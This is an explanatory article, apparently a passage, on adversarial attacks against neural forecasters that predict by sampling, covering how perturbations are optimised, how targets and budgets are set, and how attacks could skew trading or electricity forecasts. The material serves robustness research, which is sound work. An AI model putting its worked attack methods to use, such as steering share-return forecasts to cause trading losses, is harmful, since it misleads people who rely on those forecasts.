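# Adversarial robustness of neural forecasters that predict by sampling

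## How sampled forecasters work and what an attack on one is

A probabilistic forecaster is a program that takes the past values of some quantity and returns a probability distribution over its future values. Given a week of hourly electricity readings from a household, for instance, it estimates the probability of each possible course of consumption over the next day, whereas a point forecaster returns a single number for each hour. The extra information matters when a mistake in one direction is worse than a mistake in the other. A shop that stocks the median of predicted demand will run short about half the time, so its buyer needs to know how high demand might plausibly go. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, designed a neural forecaster with this sort of retail planning in mind.

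A sampled forecaster draws random values internally, so that one input yields many possible futures, which the user then summarises. Other neural networks output the wanted quantiles directly, as *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) points out. (The 90% quantile is the level that the quantity stays below with probability 90%.) An adversarial attack on a sampled forecaster is a small, deliberately chosen change to its input that shifts the possible futures in a direction the attacker wants.

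### One forecast, step by step

DeepAR is the usual example of a sampled forecaster. The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites it as the prominent one, and Amazon includes it in its SageMaker toolkit. It is a recurrent network, so it processes a series one time step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020), Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues attacked a model of this type that reads 168 hourly electricity measurements and predicts the next 24.

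1. The network reads the history. At each past hour it combines the previous measurement, any side information such as the day of the week, and the hidden state from the hour before, and computes a new hidden state. Nothing random happens here.
2. For the first future hour, the network converts the hidden state into a mean μ₁ and a standard deviation σ₁, which together fix a bell curve. (For counts, such as items sold, DeepAR can use a negative binomial distribution in place of the bell curve.)
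3. A random number generator draws a value y₁ from that curve. This amounts to drawing a standard normal number η₁ and setting y₁ = μ₁ + σ₁η₁.
4. The drawn value goes back into the network as though it were a real measurement. The network updates its hidden state and outputs μ₂ and σ₂, the generator draws y₂, and the loop continues to the horizon, here hour 24. The result is one sampled future.
5. The program returns to the end of the history and repeats the loop with new random numbers, L times in all.

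The numbers η₁, η₂ and so on are the noise draws. Their distribution does not depend on the input, and one of the main attack methods relies on this.

Suppose that μ₁ is 2.0 kilowatts and σ₁ is 0.5. In one run η₁ comes out at 1.2, the drawn value is 2.6, and the network, having just read a high value, outputs a high mean and a wide spread for the second hour. In the next run η₁ is −0.8, the drawn value is 1.6, and the second hour gets a lower mean and a narrower spread. Once y₁ is fixed, y₂ follows a bell curve. But y₁ varies from run to run, so the overall distribution of y₂ is a blend of infinitely many bell curves, one for each value that y₁ might have taken:

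p(y₂ | x) = ∫ p(y₂ | y₁, x) p(y₁ | x) dy₁

where x stands for the history. If the mean were a linear function of y₁ and the spread were constant, the blend would itself be a bell curve and a textbook formula would do. A neural network gives neither guarantee, and by hour 24 the integral runs over 23 earlier values. This is the sense in which the joint distribution has no usable closed form. The density of any one completed future is still easy to compute, since it is the product of the 24 step-by-step densities. What lacks a formula is anything that requires adding up over all futures, such as the distribution of hour 18 taken alone, or the expected total for the day.

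Training avoids the problem because the network sees the recorded value at every step, never its own draws, so each prediction is a single known curve. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between training and use and report no ill effects on accuracy. But it matters for testing robustness, because the gradient code that trained the model differentiates one-step predictions from recorded values, while an attack on a 24-hour forecast needs the gradient of a forecast in which the network receives its own draws.

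In place of the missing formula, users take an average. They choose a statistic χ, a number computed from a sampled future, such as consumption at hour 18 or the return on a share after ten days. The Monte Carlo estimate of its expected value is

E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) · (χ(y⁽¹⁾) + … + χ(y⁽ᴸ⁾))

where y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽ᴸ⁾ are the L sampled futures. The error of such an average shrinks with the square root of L, so halving it takes four times as many runs. How many runs are enough depends on how noisy the statistic is. On share prices, where their model reads 241 daily closes and predicts ten more, Dang-Nhu and colleagues needed at least 1,000 sampled futures before its trading results matched those of an ordinary point-forecasting network. With 10,000 futures the 95% confidence interval around the estimated return was about 0.01 wide, or one percentage point. By the square-root rule, 100 futures would leave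 an interval of around ten percentage points, which is hopeless for deciding whether to buy.

### Three places where the randomness can sit

Every sampled forecaster contains latent variables, which are random quantities that the model draws internally and that do not appear in the data. An attacker has to handle them differently depending on where they enter the model.

In DeepAR, the randomness is in the values that the loop feeds back. The model draws noise once per time step, and each draw affects everything after it.

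A second design draws a latent code once and reuses it. *AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) predicts the paths of pedestrians and vehicles, which depend on intentions that no sensor records, such as whether a driver means to turn left or right. The model represents each road user's intention by a code of 32 numbers. It draws the codes once for each sampled future and attaches them to the decoder's input at every time step. The decoder feeds its own predicted positions back, much as DeepAR does, but adds no further randomness, so the whole path is fixed once the codes are drawn. The observed paths determine the distribution from which the codes are drawn. A change to those paths can therefore distort the forecast both by making different intentions likely and by altering how the decoder continues the path under a given intention.

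At test time, AgentFormer replaces plain random draws with a learned sampler that pushes its futures (five or ten in the driving tests) apart. This complicates measurement because an average over those futures is no longer a Monte Carlo estimate under the model's original distribution of codes.

Diffusion models put the randomness in a third place. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and generates new data by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. *Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Rasul, Seward and colleagues, 2021) presents TimeGrad, which predicts many series at once in this way. For each future time step, TimeGrad draws a vector of white noise and refines it over 100 denoising steps. In each step, the network estimates the remaining noise and subtracts part of it, and every step except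 the last then adds a little fresh noise. A recurrent network's hidden state guides the denoising, and TimeGrad feeds the finished vector back into that network before starting the next time step. For a 24-hour forecast of 370 electricity series, one sampled future uses 888,000 random numbers, compared with 8,880 for DeepAR on the same series.

The combination is common but not necessary. GenCast, Google's weather model, also uses it, while the diffusion forecaster CSDI has no feedback loop. *Effective Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Fourier Adaptive Noise-Separated Diffusion* (2025) attributes TimeGrad's growing errors over long horizons to the feedback loop.

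### Adversarial perturbations and the attacker's access

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) defines an adversarial sample for forecasting as an input x + δ, where the perturbation δ is small and makes the model's output deviate significantly from its output on x. The attack happens at prediction time and doesn't change the model's weights. The attacker finds δ by optimisation, so its entries combine to shift the output, whereas ordinary measurement errors of the same size point in all directions and partly cancel.

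The idea of an adversarial attack comes from image classification, where an attack has clearly succeeded if the label changes. A forecast has no label, so Dang-Nhu and colleagues define the attacker's goal as bringing the expected value of a chosen statistic close to a chosen target.

Attackers are usually assumed to have one of two levels of access to the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, consider this plausible for weather forecasting because developers generally publish the leading models in full. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the resulting forecasts, as a customer of an online service would. Such an attacker can change one input value at a time and estimate a gradient from how the forecasts change, or try random changes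 and keep those that help. Zhang and colleagues used both techniques. Their reported results for Chronos, a forecaster that limits the use of gradients by converting its input into discrete symbols, come from the random-search method. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) assumes even less access and demonstrates attacks built without any knowledge of the forecaster, though it measures the damage on point forecasts.

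Even a white-box attacker, who knows a sampled forecaster's weights, doesn't know the noise draws for the forecast under attack, because the victim's computer will generate them later. The attacker can test perturbations on other draws from the same distribution, and has to find one that works across them.

### Why randomness gets in the attacker's way

A sampled forecaster can give different outputs when run twice on the same perturbed input, whereas an ordinary network gives the same output each time. If predicted consumption at hour 18 is 2.1 kilowatts in one run without the perturbation and 1.6 in one run with it, the drop may come entirely from the noise draws. A fair comparison averages over many runs or uses the same draws with and without the perturbation. The noise also makes it harder to search for δ. Imgrund and colleagues observe that the impact of a perturbation depends heavily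 on the particular noise from which the diffusion process starts, so an attacker who optimises against a single draw may find a change that works for that draw and few others. The problem is worse for black-box attackers because they estimate a gradient by dividing the difference between two noisy outputs by a very small number, which magnifies the noise.

The other difficulty is computing the gradient. White-box attacks on ordinary networks use backpropagation, which computes how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. Here the attacker needs the response of an average over all possible futures, and that average has no formula to differentiate. The attacker can't directly differentiate a single run either, because step 3 of the loop gets y₁ from a random number generator, and how y₁ would change with the input is undefined until someone specifies how the draw depends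 on the input. The score-function and reparameterization estimators are two ways of accounting for that dependence.

Latent codes raise the same obstacle. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, found that drawing the code at random obscured the gradients that guide an attack, so they used the mean code instead while searching for the perturbation. A badly estimated gradient produces a weak attack, and a forecaster that survives a weak attack can appear robust in test results even if it isn't.

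### Which models researchers have attacked

Work on the problem in this form dates from March 2020, when Dang-Nhu and colleagues released what they described as the first attack on networks that output a sequence of probability distributions. Yoon and colleagues later also credited them with being first. Earlier attacks on time series had mostly targeted classifiers. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), attacks on point forecasters usually adapted image attacks by replacing the classification error with a regression error. That change is enough when the model outputs one number per step, but it does not address the sampling problem.

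Recurrent forecasters remained the main target for a while. Yoon and colleagues attacked DeepAR again to test a defence. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) turned to models that predict many related series together, and showed that altering a few series could spoil the forecast for another. Research on self-driving cars attacked latent-code models. Cao and colleagues tested AgentFormer, as did *AdvDO* (2022), which used only paths that a real vehicle could drive. Zhang and colleagues tested six foundation models, which are large forecasters pretrained on data from many fields and applied to new series without further training. Only some of the six produce distributions, and the main results concern the accuracy of point forecasts. Diffusion forecasters followed in 2025, when Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast.

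## Stating the goal of the attack

An attack on an image classifier usually starts from a simple problem, which is to find the smallest change to the image that makes the classifier return a label of the attacker's choosing. In symbols:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

where f is the classifier, x the image, t the wanted label and ‖δ‖ the size of the perturbation. Dang-Nhu and colleagues make two changes to this problem so that it fits a sampled forecaster.

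They first drop the equality. A label either matches or doesn't, but an attacker who wants a forecast of 3.0 kilowatts will be nearly as happy with 3.1, and insisting on exactly 3.0 makes the search harder for no gain. So the attacker minimises a distance φ between the output and the target, and the size of the perturbation becomes a constraint, with the budget ε as its upper limit:

minimise φ(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

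The other change replaces the single output f(x + δ) with the expected value of a statistic:

minimise φ(E[χ(y) | x + δ], t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is a future that the forecaster samples given the perturbed input. Yoon and colleagues use the squared distance for φ and let χ and t be vectors, so that one attack can target several numbers at once.

A hard limit on ‖δ‖ is awkward for gradient descent, and in practice Dang-Nhu and colleagues minimise a sum:

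‖δ‖ + c · φ(E[χ(y) | x + δ], t)

The constant c sets how heavily a miss is weighted against the size of the perturbation. The right value isn't known in advance, so the share-price experiments used nine values of c, from 0.01 to 1,000,000, and kept the best result that stayed within the budget. The electricity experiments used 18 values between 0.1 and 300. The right value depends heavily on the scale of the statistic. A miss of 0.03 in a predicted return gives a squared distance of only 0.0009, which a small c would make negligible. A test that tries a single c may therefore report a weak attack only because c was badly chosen.

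### Choosing the statistic

The natural choice for χ is the number someone will act on. Dang-Nhu and colleagues give five such numbers for share prices. In the table, x₋₁ is the last known price, h is the number of days ahead, and π is a price level written as a multiple of x₋₁. The symbol 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Statistic | χ(y) | Decision it feeds |
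|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return | y_h/x₋₁ − 1 | Whether to buy or sell the share today |
| European call | max(0, y_h/x₋₁ − π) | What to pay for the right to buy the share at level π on day h |
| European put | max(0, π − y_h/x₋₁) | What to pay for the right to sell it at level π on day h |
| Limit sell | 1[max(y₁, …, y_h)/x₋₁ ≥ π] | Whether to count on an order that sells once the price rises to π |
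| Limit buy | 1[min(y₁, …, y_h)/x₋₁ ≤ π] | Whether to count on an order that buys once the price falls to π |

In their main comparison, h is 10, π is 1 for the two options, and the limit orders are 5% above and below the last price. They used all five statistics to judge the model's forecasts, but their attacks on share prices targeted only the cumulative return.

For the options, it matters that the program computes the statistic for each sampled future before averaging. Suppose that the predicted price ratio y_h/x₋₁ follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. The call formula with π = 1 gives a payoff of zero when applied to the mean, but the expected payoff is about 0.02, because the option pays when the price rises and pays nothing otherwise. If a perturbation doubles the standard deviation to 0.10 and leaves the mean at 1, the expected payoff doubles to 0.04,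 so an attacker can inflate the price of a call without changing the expected return.

The statistic for a limit order is 1 if the price touches the level at some point in the ten days and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of a touch. This probability depends on how the prices on different days move together as well as on each day's own distribution. Such a statistic has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the plain reparameterization estimator does not work.

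Most other tests have used simpler statistics. For electricity, Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked consumption at hour 18. Yoon and colleagues attacked either the first or the last step of the forecast. On road-traffic data, Liu and colleagues attacked four values together, the last two hours of two series. Each result covers little beyond the chosen statistic. A forecaster that resists an attack on its final hour may still be vulnerable to one on the daily total, where small shifts across 24 hours add up.

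### Setting the target

The literature review in *INTARG* (2026) distinguishes attacks that only degrade a forecast from attacks that steer it, for example by making it consistently too high. Attacks that steer the forecast are targeted and require a value for t.

When the forecast feeds a yes-or-no decision, t should lie beyond the decision threshold by some margin. Dang-Nhu and colleagues label a share "buy" if the 95% confidence interval around its estimated return lies entirely above a threshold τ, "sell" if it lies entirely below, and "uncertain" otherwise. They set τ to the shares' actual average return, which makes "buy" and "sell" about equally common. They aim for τ + 0.03 to force a "buy" and τ − 0.03 to force a "sell". A target of exactly τ would leave the share "uncertain", because the interval would straddle the threshold. The margin of 0.03 is about three times the width of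 the interval computed from 10,000 sampled futures, which is ample if the attack reaches its target.

Where there is no threshold, the target can be a multiple of the original forecast. In the electricity attack, Dang-Nhu and colleagues estimate the expected consumption y* on the clean input, then aim for 0.5y* or 1.5y*. The target can also be a whole sequence of values. *Fre-CW* (2025) defines a targeted attack on a point forecaster as bringing its output as close as possible to a preset sequence.

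An untargeted attack has no preferred destination. Yoon and colleagues define it as the perturbation within the budget that moves the expected forecast furthest from where it was:

maximise ‖E[χ(y) | x + δ] − E[χ(y) | x]‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This objective is hard to optimise because the two expectations are equal at δ = 0 and the gradient there is zero, so a search that starts from the clean input has no direction to follow. Yoon and colleagues instead solve the targeted problem for several targets and several values of the constant that weights the distance from the target, then report the largest error among the perturbations that fit the budget. Liu and colleagues do the same with two targets, 0.5 and 2.0 times a prediction drawn from the unattacked model. The largest error found is a lower bound on the possible damage, since an untried target might have caused more.

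The definition of the attack's goal uses distance from the original forecast, but the experiments measure error against the value later recorded. If the model predicts 2.0 kilowatts and the recorded value is 2.6, an attack that moves the forecast to 2.6 changes it substantially but reduces its error to zero. Trying targets on both sides of the forecast partly solves this problem, but choosing the worst result afterwards requires the true future value, which a tester has and a real attacker does not.

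Some users care only about how forecasts compare with one another. A long-short trader buys the k shares with the highest predicted returns and sells short the k with the lowest, so an attacker profits by turning the ranking upside down. For this case Dang-Nhu and colleagues give each share its own target:

t = τ − α · (χ(ỹ) − τ)

where ỹ is the share's true future and α is 0.1. Take τ = 0.01. A share that will really gain 21% gets a target of −0.01, and one that will really lose 19% gets 0.03, so a successful attack has the trader selling the winner and buying the loser. The factor α is there because a model's expected returns vary far less than actual returns do, and no small perturbation will make the model predict a fall of 19%.

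This target also uses the true future, so the attack measures a trader's worst-case loss and overstates what a manipulator could plan in advance. A manipulator could instead replace χ(ỹ) with the model's own clean forecast, keeping α near 1 because the forecast is already on the right scale. This would reverse the model's ranking, and the trader's loss would depend on how good that ranking was.

### Conditioning on a future observation

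Sometimes the user wants a forecast that assumes something about the future, such as a price of at least 3 on day ten. Dang-Nhu and colleagues write the assumed observation as z and put E[χ(y) | x + δ, z] into the objective. They suggest conditioning on z to fill gaps left by failed sensors, include a prior belief about how a series will develop, and price certain financial contracts.

The forecaster can't sample directly from futures that satisfy z, because it generates values from left to right and z concerns a later one. The remedy is importance weighting. The program draws L futures in the usual way, gives each a weight w equal to the probability that z holds in that future, and takes a weighted average:

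E[χ(y) | x, z] ≈ (w₁χ(y⁽¹⁾) + … + w_Lχ(y⁽ᴸ⁾)) / (w₁ + … + w_L)

The weights come from Bayes' rule, which makes the density of a future given z proportional to its unconditional density times the probability of z given that future. If z is always true, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to the plain Monte Carlo estimate.

For example, one common type of barrier option is a call that comes into existence only if the share price reaches a preset level before the option expires. Sampled futures that reach the level get weight 1 and the rest get 0, so the estimate is the average payoff over those that reach it. If only 50 of 1,000 futures do, the estimate's error is roughly four and a half times as large as it would be with all 1,000. A perturbation that makes the level harder to reach leaves even fewer samples, and a search can then end up exploiting chance outcomes in a few of them.

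Ignoring interest, the option's price is its expected payoff, which is the conditional average multiplied by the probability of reaching the barrier. A perturbation could raise one of these factors while lowering the other, so an attacker who cares about the price should use an ordinary statistic that equals the payoff when the future reaches the barrier and zero otherwise.

In their test, Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked the five-day return on the assumption that the day-ten price would be exactly 1.0008 times the last known price. They chose this figure to keep the "buy" and "sell" groups about equal. Almost no sampled future has exactly this price, so the weights must be probability densities instead of 0s and 1s. In a model like DeepAR, one can sample the first nine days and then use the height of the tenth day's bell curve at the required price as the weight.

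### Targets that are too far or too near, and means that don't move

Liu and colleagues give the example of a target of 100 times the prediction, which no small perturbation will reach. The attack still pushes the forecast upwards, so it may do plenty of damage, but the remaining distance to the target is no longer a sensible measure of success. A distant target also upsets the balance in the penalised objective. With a squared distance, the pull towards the target is proportional to the distance, so at the start of the search a target of 100 times the forecast pulls about 200 times as hard as one of 1.5 times the forecast. Values of c that worked for the nearer target will then tend to produce perturbations well over the budget.

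A target can also be too near. If the attacker's budget could double the forecast but the target is 1.5 times the forecast, the attack stops at the target because the squared distance penalises any overshoot. This suits an attacker who wants that value, but it understates how far the forecast can move.

An attack can also do damage without changing the mean. Suppose that predicted consumption at hour 18 is normally distributed with mean 2.0 kilowatts and standard deviation 0.3, so the chance of exceeding 3.0 is about 1 in 2,300. If a perturbation leaves the mean alone and raises the standard deviation to 0.8, the chance rises to more than 1 in 10. Somebody who holds reserve capacity against high demand would then hold far too much. A test with χ = y₁₈ would not detect this change, nor would the untargeted definition above with the same χ, because both compare only expected values. Setting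 χ to 1[y₁₈ > 3.0] would detect it. Yoon and colleagues also consider an attacker who may pick any statistic from a large family, which leads to measures of distance between whole distributions.

### Two squared losses

With a squared distance, the objective is (E[χ] − t)². It is easy to write E[(χ − t)²] instead, by squaring the distance for each sampled future and averaging afterwards. In code the difference is the order of two operations, but the two losses ask for different forecasts:

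E[(χ − t)²] = (E[χ] − t)² + Var(χ)

The attack can minimise either (E[χ] − t)² or E[(χ − t)²], where χ is a statistic of a sampled future and t is the target value. The second objective equals the first plus the variance of χ across sampled futures. Minimising the first brings the average to the target but doesn't restrict the spread around it. Minimising the second also pushes the statistic of each future close to the target, so the forecaster must make a wrong prediction with high confidence.

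The losses (E[χ] − t)² and E[(χ − t)²] can rank attacks differently. Suppose the target t is 3.0 kilowatts, and one perturbation produces a forecast with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 1.0, while another produces a forecast with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.3. The first forecast has the lower (E[χ] − t)², at 0 against 0.25, but the second has the lower E[(χ − t)²], at 0.34 against 1.0. An attacker who wants to shift a trader's expected return should prefer the first, while one who wants a grid operator to see no chance of a demand peak needs a narrow forecast like the second.

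Liu and colleagues use both losses. Their attack minimises ‖E[χ] − t‖². Their defence trains the forecaster against a perturbation generator, which is trained to maximise E‖z′ − z‖², where z′ is a sampled future and z is the recorded one. Spread increases this second loss, so the generator can raise it by making the forecast vaguer without moving its mean. The forecaster may therefore train partly against a kind of damage that the paper's attack is not designed to cause.

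An attacker can also make this choice by accident, through the number of samples. If the program estimates E[χ] from L futures and squares the distance to t, the result exceeds (E[χ] − t)² by Var(χ)/L on average. At L = 50, the number that Dang-Nhu and colleagues use for each gradient step, the excess is 2% of the variance. At L = 1 it is the full variance, so an attack that draws a single future per step minimises E[(χ − t)²] whatever its stated objective.

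## Setting what the attacker may change, and by how much

The budget ε caps the size of the perturbation, so a tester has to decide how to measure size. The decision also shapes the attack. A small perturbation changes the expected statistic by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where n is the number of values in the input and gᵢ is the rate at which the expected statistic responds to the i-th value. The perturbation that makes this sum largest for a given ε depends on the measure:

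| Measure | Definition | Strongest small perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | The largest absolute value among the δᵢ | Every value changes by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of gᵢ |
| Euclidean norm | (Σδᵢ²)^½ | δᵢ is proportional to gᵢ |
| Relative norm | (Σ(δᵢ/xᵢ)²)^½ | δᵢ is proportional to xᵢ²gᵢ |
| Number of series touched | The count of series with any change | All changes fall on the few series with the most influence |
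| Standard deviation per variable | The spread of the δᵢ around their average, computed for each variable | δᵢ is proportional to gᵢ minus its average within the variable, plus a constant that uses no budget |

### What each measure suits

The maximum norm is the most common choice, according to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*. It suits sensors with a stated tolerance, such as ±0.1 kilowatts, because the limit applies to each reading separately and doesn't depend on the length of the input. But it allows the attacker to change every reading in the same direction. Adding 0.1 kilowatts to each of 168 hourly readings adds 16.8 kilowatt-hours to the recorded week.

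How much a given ε lets an attacker change also depends on how the data are scaled. *INTARG* rescales electricity readings so that the smallest and largest values in an initial stretch of data become 0 and 1, and gives an example with ε = 0.05. For a household that peaks at 10 kilowatts and usually draws 0.5, that ε would let an attacker double a typical reading.

The Euclidean norm limits the total squared change. A budget of 1 kilowatt allows a change of 1 kilowatt in a single hour or about 0.08 kilowatts in each of 168 hours. The norm suits cases where one large change is easier to notice than many small ones. A fixed budget works badly across series of different magnitudes, since 1 kilowatt is trivial for a factory but large for a flat.

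Dang-Nhu and colleagues use the relative norm for share prices because the fraction of a company that one share represents is arbitrary. A change of one dollar is 5% of a 20-dollar share and 0.5% of a 200-dollar one, though the two companies may be worth the same. Dang-Nhu and colleagues also require the perturbed prices to stay positive. Yoon and colleagues apply the same norm to electricity, road traffic, exchange rates and the M4-Daily collection of daily series.

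The relative norm fails for values at or near zero. If a shop sold nothing on Tuesday, measuring a change to Tuesday's figure requires dividing by zero. The norm also makes little sense for quantities whose zero point is arbitrary, since 2% of 20 degrees Celsius is 0.4 degrees, while 2% of the same temperature in kelvin is almost 6. Because the strongest perturbation is proportional to xᵢ², an hour with twice the consumption receives four times the change in kilowatts for the same gᵢ, so an attack under this norm tends to alter the peaks.

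Share prices pose a further problem because the model of Dang-Nhu and colleagues converts them to daily returns before using them. Raising all 241 prices by 0.64% uses a budget of 0.1 but leaves every return unchanged. Raising one price by 1% raises that day's return by about one percentage point and lowers the next day's by about the same amount. The last price needs particular care because it is also the denominator of the cumulative return. If a program starts the forecast from a perturbed last price but divides by the clean one, a 1.6% increase in that price raises the apparent return by about 1.6 percentage points, even if the network's predicted returns don't change.

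A limit on the number of series changed is appropriate when the attacker has broken into a few of many sensors. Liu and colleagues use such a limit and do not let the attacker alter the series whose forecast is the target. This limit does not restrict the size of each change, so a tester needs a second limit on size.

Imgrund and colleagues limit the perturbation's standard deviation separately for each weather variable, which avoids combining quantities with different units, such as temperature and wind speed. But a standard deviation averages over the whole map, so a small limit can still allow large local changes. On a grid of a million points, a limit of 0.1 degrees allows a change of 10 degrees at 100 of them. A constant offset has a standard deviation of zero, so a tester who uses this measure should also limit the average change.

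### Converting a budget into percentages

Dang-Nhu and colleagues report that a relative norm of 0.016 is enough to cause trading losses. They equate this budget to a change of 1.6% in one price, 0.51% in each of ten prices or 0.16% in each of 100. Spread equally over all 241 prices in the input, it allows a change of 0.10% in each. A budget of ε spread equally over n values allows a relative change of ε/√n in each. The table applies this rule to budgets from Dang-Nhu and colleagues (the first three rows) and from Yoon and colleagues (the last two).

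| Data | Values in the input | ε | All on one value | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 241 days | 0.016 | 1.6% | 0.10% |
| Share prices | 241 days | 0.1 | 10% | 0.64% |
| Electricity | 168 hours | 0.9 | 90% | 6.9%, if the norm is relative |
| Exchange rates | 120 days | 0.2 | 20% | 1.8% |
| Exchange rates | 120 days | 1.4 | 140% | 12.8% |

The electricity row is conditional because Dang-Nhu and colleagues define the relative norm for share prices and don't state which norm their electricity budgets use. Their model first divides each 168-hour input by its own average. If ε is the plain Euclidean norm of these scaled readings, then 0.9 allows a change of 6.9% of that week's average consumption in every hour. This is similar in size to the row's figure but affects peaks and quiet hours differently. If ε is in raw kilowatts, the change is 0.07 kilowatts in every hour, and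 how much that matters depends on the household.

Some of these budgets are large. With ε = 1.4, an attacker could move an exchange rate by almost 13% on each of 120 days, whereas major currencies usually move by less than 1% in a day. Any relative budget of 1 or more lets the attacker set one value to zero.

The same ε also allows different changes in inputs of different lengths. A relative norm of 0.5 allows a 6.7% change to each of 56 values, the context length Yoon and colleagues use for M4-Daily, but a 3.2% change to each of 241. Doing better at the same ε therefore doesn't show that a model with a 241-day input is more robust than one with a 56-day input.

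Dividing by √n gives the root-mean-square percentage change, which is easier to compare, but input length can still distort the comparison. Suppose a forecaster depends mostly on the last ten hours and the attacker changes only those. Lengthening the input from 10 hours to 110 leaves the attack as strong as before, but the root-mean-square change falls to less than a third of its earlier value. A report should therefore also give the largest single change and show where in the input the changes fall.

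Measurement accuracy is a reasonable basis for choosing ε. Independent random errors with a relative standard deviation of s have a relative norm of about s√n. For a meter with 1% errors and a 168-hour input this is 0.13, so an attack with ε = 0.13 is about as large as ordinary meter noise. By the same calculation, an electricity budget of 0.9 matches a meter with 6.9% errors. The tester can then compare the damage from the attack with the damage from random noise of the same norm. Any extra damage from the attack comes from how the attacker arranged the changes.

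### One change per time step

A norm bound limits the size of the attacker's changes but doesn't ensure that anybody could make them in a working system. Three papers from 2026 propose limits that take into account whether an attack is feasible. All three study attacks on point forecasters, so their limits carry over to sampled forecasters more readily than their error figures do.

A forecaster in regular use runs again whenever new data arrive. With hourly updates and a 168-hour input, each reading is part of the input to 168 successive forecasts. Most attacks search for a separate δ for each forecast, and may raise Monday's noon reading by 3% in one forecast and lower it by 2% in the next. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* points out that this is impossible for an attacker who alters the data, because a reading becomes part of a fixed record once the system has stored it. (An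 attacker who intercepts every request to the model could still do it.)

The paper's remedy is to allow one change dₜ for each time step t. The perturbation for a forecast whose input starts at hour t is then

δ = (dₜ, dₜ₊₁, …, dₜ₊ₙ₋₁)

and the next forecast uses the same numbers shifted by one place. For 1,000 successive forecasts with 168-hour inputs, the attacker chooses 1,167 numbers instead of 168,000. A change that helps the attack on one forecast may weaken the attack on another.

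To find these numbers, the method computes the gradient of the forecast error for each input and combines the gradients from the same time step. A momentum term steadies the updates by carrying over part of the previous search directions. The paper tests the method on three benchmark datasets and four forecasting models. With one change per time step, it does more damage than the competing attacks, both when the attacker has the model's weights and when the attacker builds the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. In the second setting, it also does more damage than they do without the limit of one change per time step.

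The same idea would work on a forecaster that predicts by sampling, with the gradient of an expected statistic in place of the gradient of the error, but it would take a lot of computation. At 50 sampled futures per gradient, the updates for one reading would use 168 × 50 = 8,400 sampled futures.

The rule also affects how to read the earlier results on share prices. The test data of Dang-Nhu and colleagues cover eight years of the companies in the S&P 500 index and contain about a million inputs, or roughly one for each share on each trading day. Consecutive inputs for the same share therefore have 240 of their 241 prices in common, but the attack perturbs each input separately. An attacker would have to alter the same past prices differently each day to cause the reported trading losses. The results still measure how sensitive each forecast is, but they overstate what someone could do by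 tampering with a price database once.

### Attacking while the data arrive

Using one change per time step doesn't make an attack possible in real time. The combined gradient for a Monday reading draws on forecasts whose inputs run into the following week, and the error in those forecasts depends on even later values. An attacker who rewrites a stored archive has all of this data, but one who alters readings as they arrive must choose Monday's change before the later data exists.

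A live attacker is also more limited, because they can change only the newest reading at any moment. Older readings are fixed, including those already altered. An attacker who gained access ten hours ago controls at most ten of the 168 hourly values in the input, so a test that perturbs the whole input assumes an attacker who has had access for a week.

*INTARG* studies a white-box attacker who keeps only a short, rolling window of recent data and chooses when to act. The target, a convolutional network that applies small learned filters to neighbouring readings, predicts electricity use one step ahead. A separate procedure fits a lower and an upper quantile for each prediction, then widens the interval between them until it covers the desired share of held-out readings. The attacker acts when the current interval is wide compared with recent ones, for example when it is in the widest tenth.

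As written, the rule triggers attacks when the forecaster is least certain. The paper describes these as moments of high confidence and defines a wider prediction interval as a sign of more confidence, but a wider interval normally indicates less. A forecaster that predicts by sampling would provide the same signal through the spread of its sampled futures, with no extra computation.

The data are about two million minute-by-minute readings from one household and about 500,000 from each of 25 houses in the Austin, Texas, area. By attacking fewer than 10% of time steps, the method raises the root-mean-square error by a factor of up to 2.17 on the single household and up to 2.42 on the Texas houses. These figures use only the attacked steps. If the clean error were the same at every step, a factor of 2.42 on a tenth of the steps would raise the error over the whole series by about 22%. Clean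 errors are probably larger when the interval is wide, so a fair comparison uses the clean error on the same steps. Comparing with the average error would count the difficulty of the chosen steps as an effect of the attack.

The attacks in *INTARG* are standard gradient methods from image classification. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, changes every input value by ε in whichever direction increases the error. This appears to require the true future value, which a live attacker doesn't have. For a one-step forecast ŷ and a true value y, the derivative of the squared error is

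2(ŷ − y) · ∂ŷ/∂xᵢ

The method keeps only the sign of this expression, so all that matters about y is whether the forecast is above or below it. The attacker only needs to guess which, though a wrong guess will push the forecast towards the truth. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* describes an earlier method by Jiao and colleagues that trains a classifier to make this guess.

An attacker with a fixed target, such as half the clean forecast, doesn't need to know the future value, because the clean forecast depends only on data already recorded.

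### Changing what the sensors measure

Some attackers change the quantity being forecast rather than the recorded data. Dang-Nhu and colleagues motivate their work on share prices with the example of a trader who manipulates the market by buying and then selling. The trades move the price and prompt others to react, and every forecaster that follows the share receives an accurate record of the manipulated price. Here the attacker keeps the perturbation small because moving a price costs money and attracts attention.

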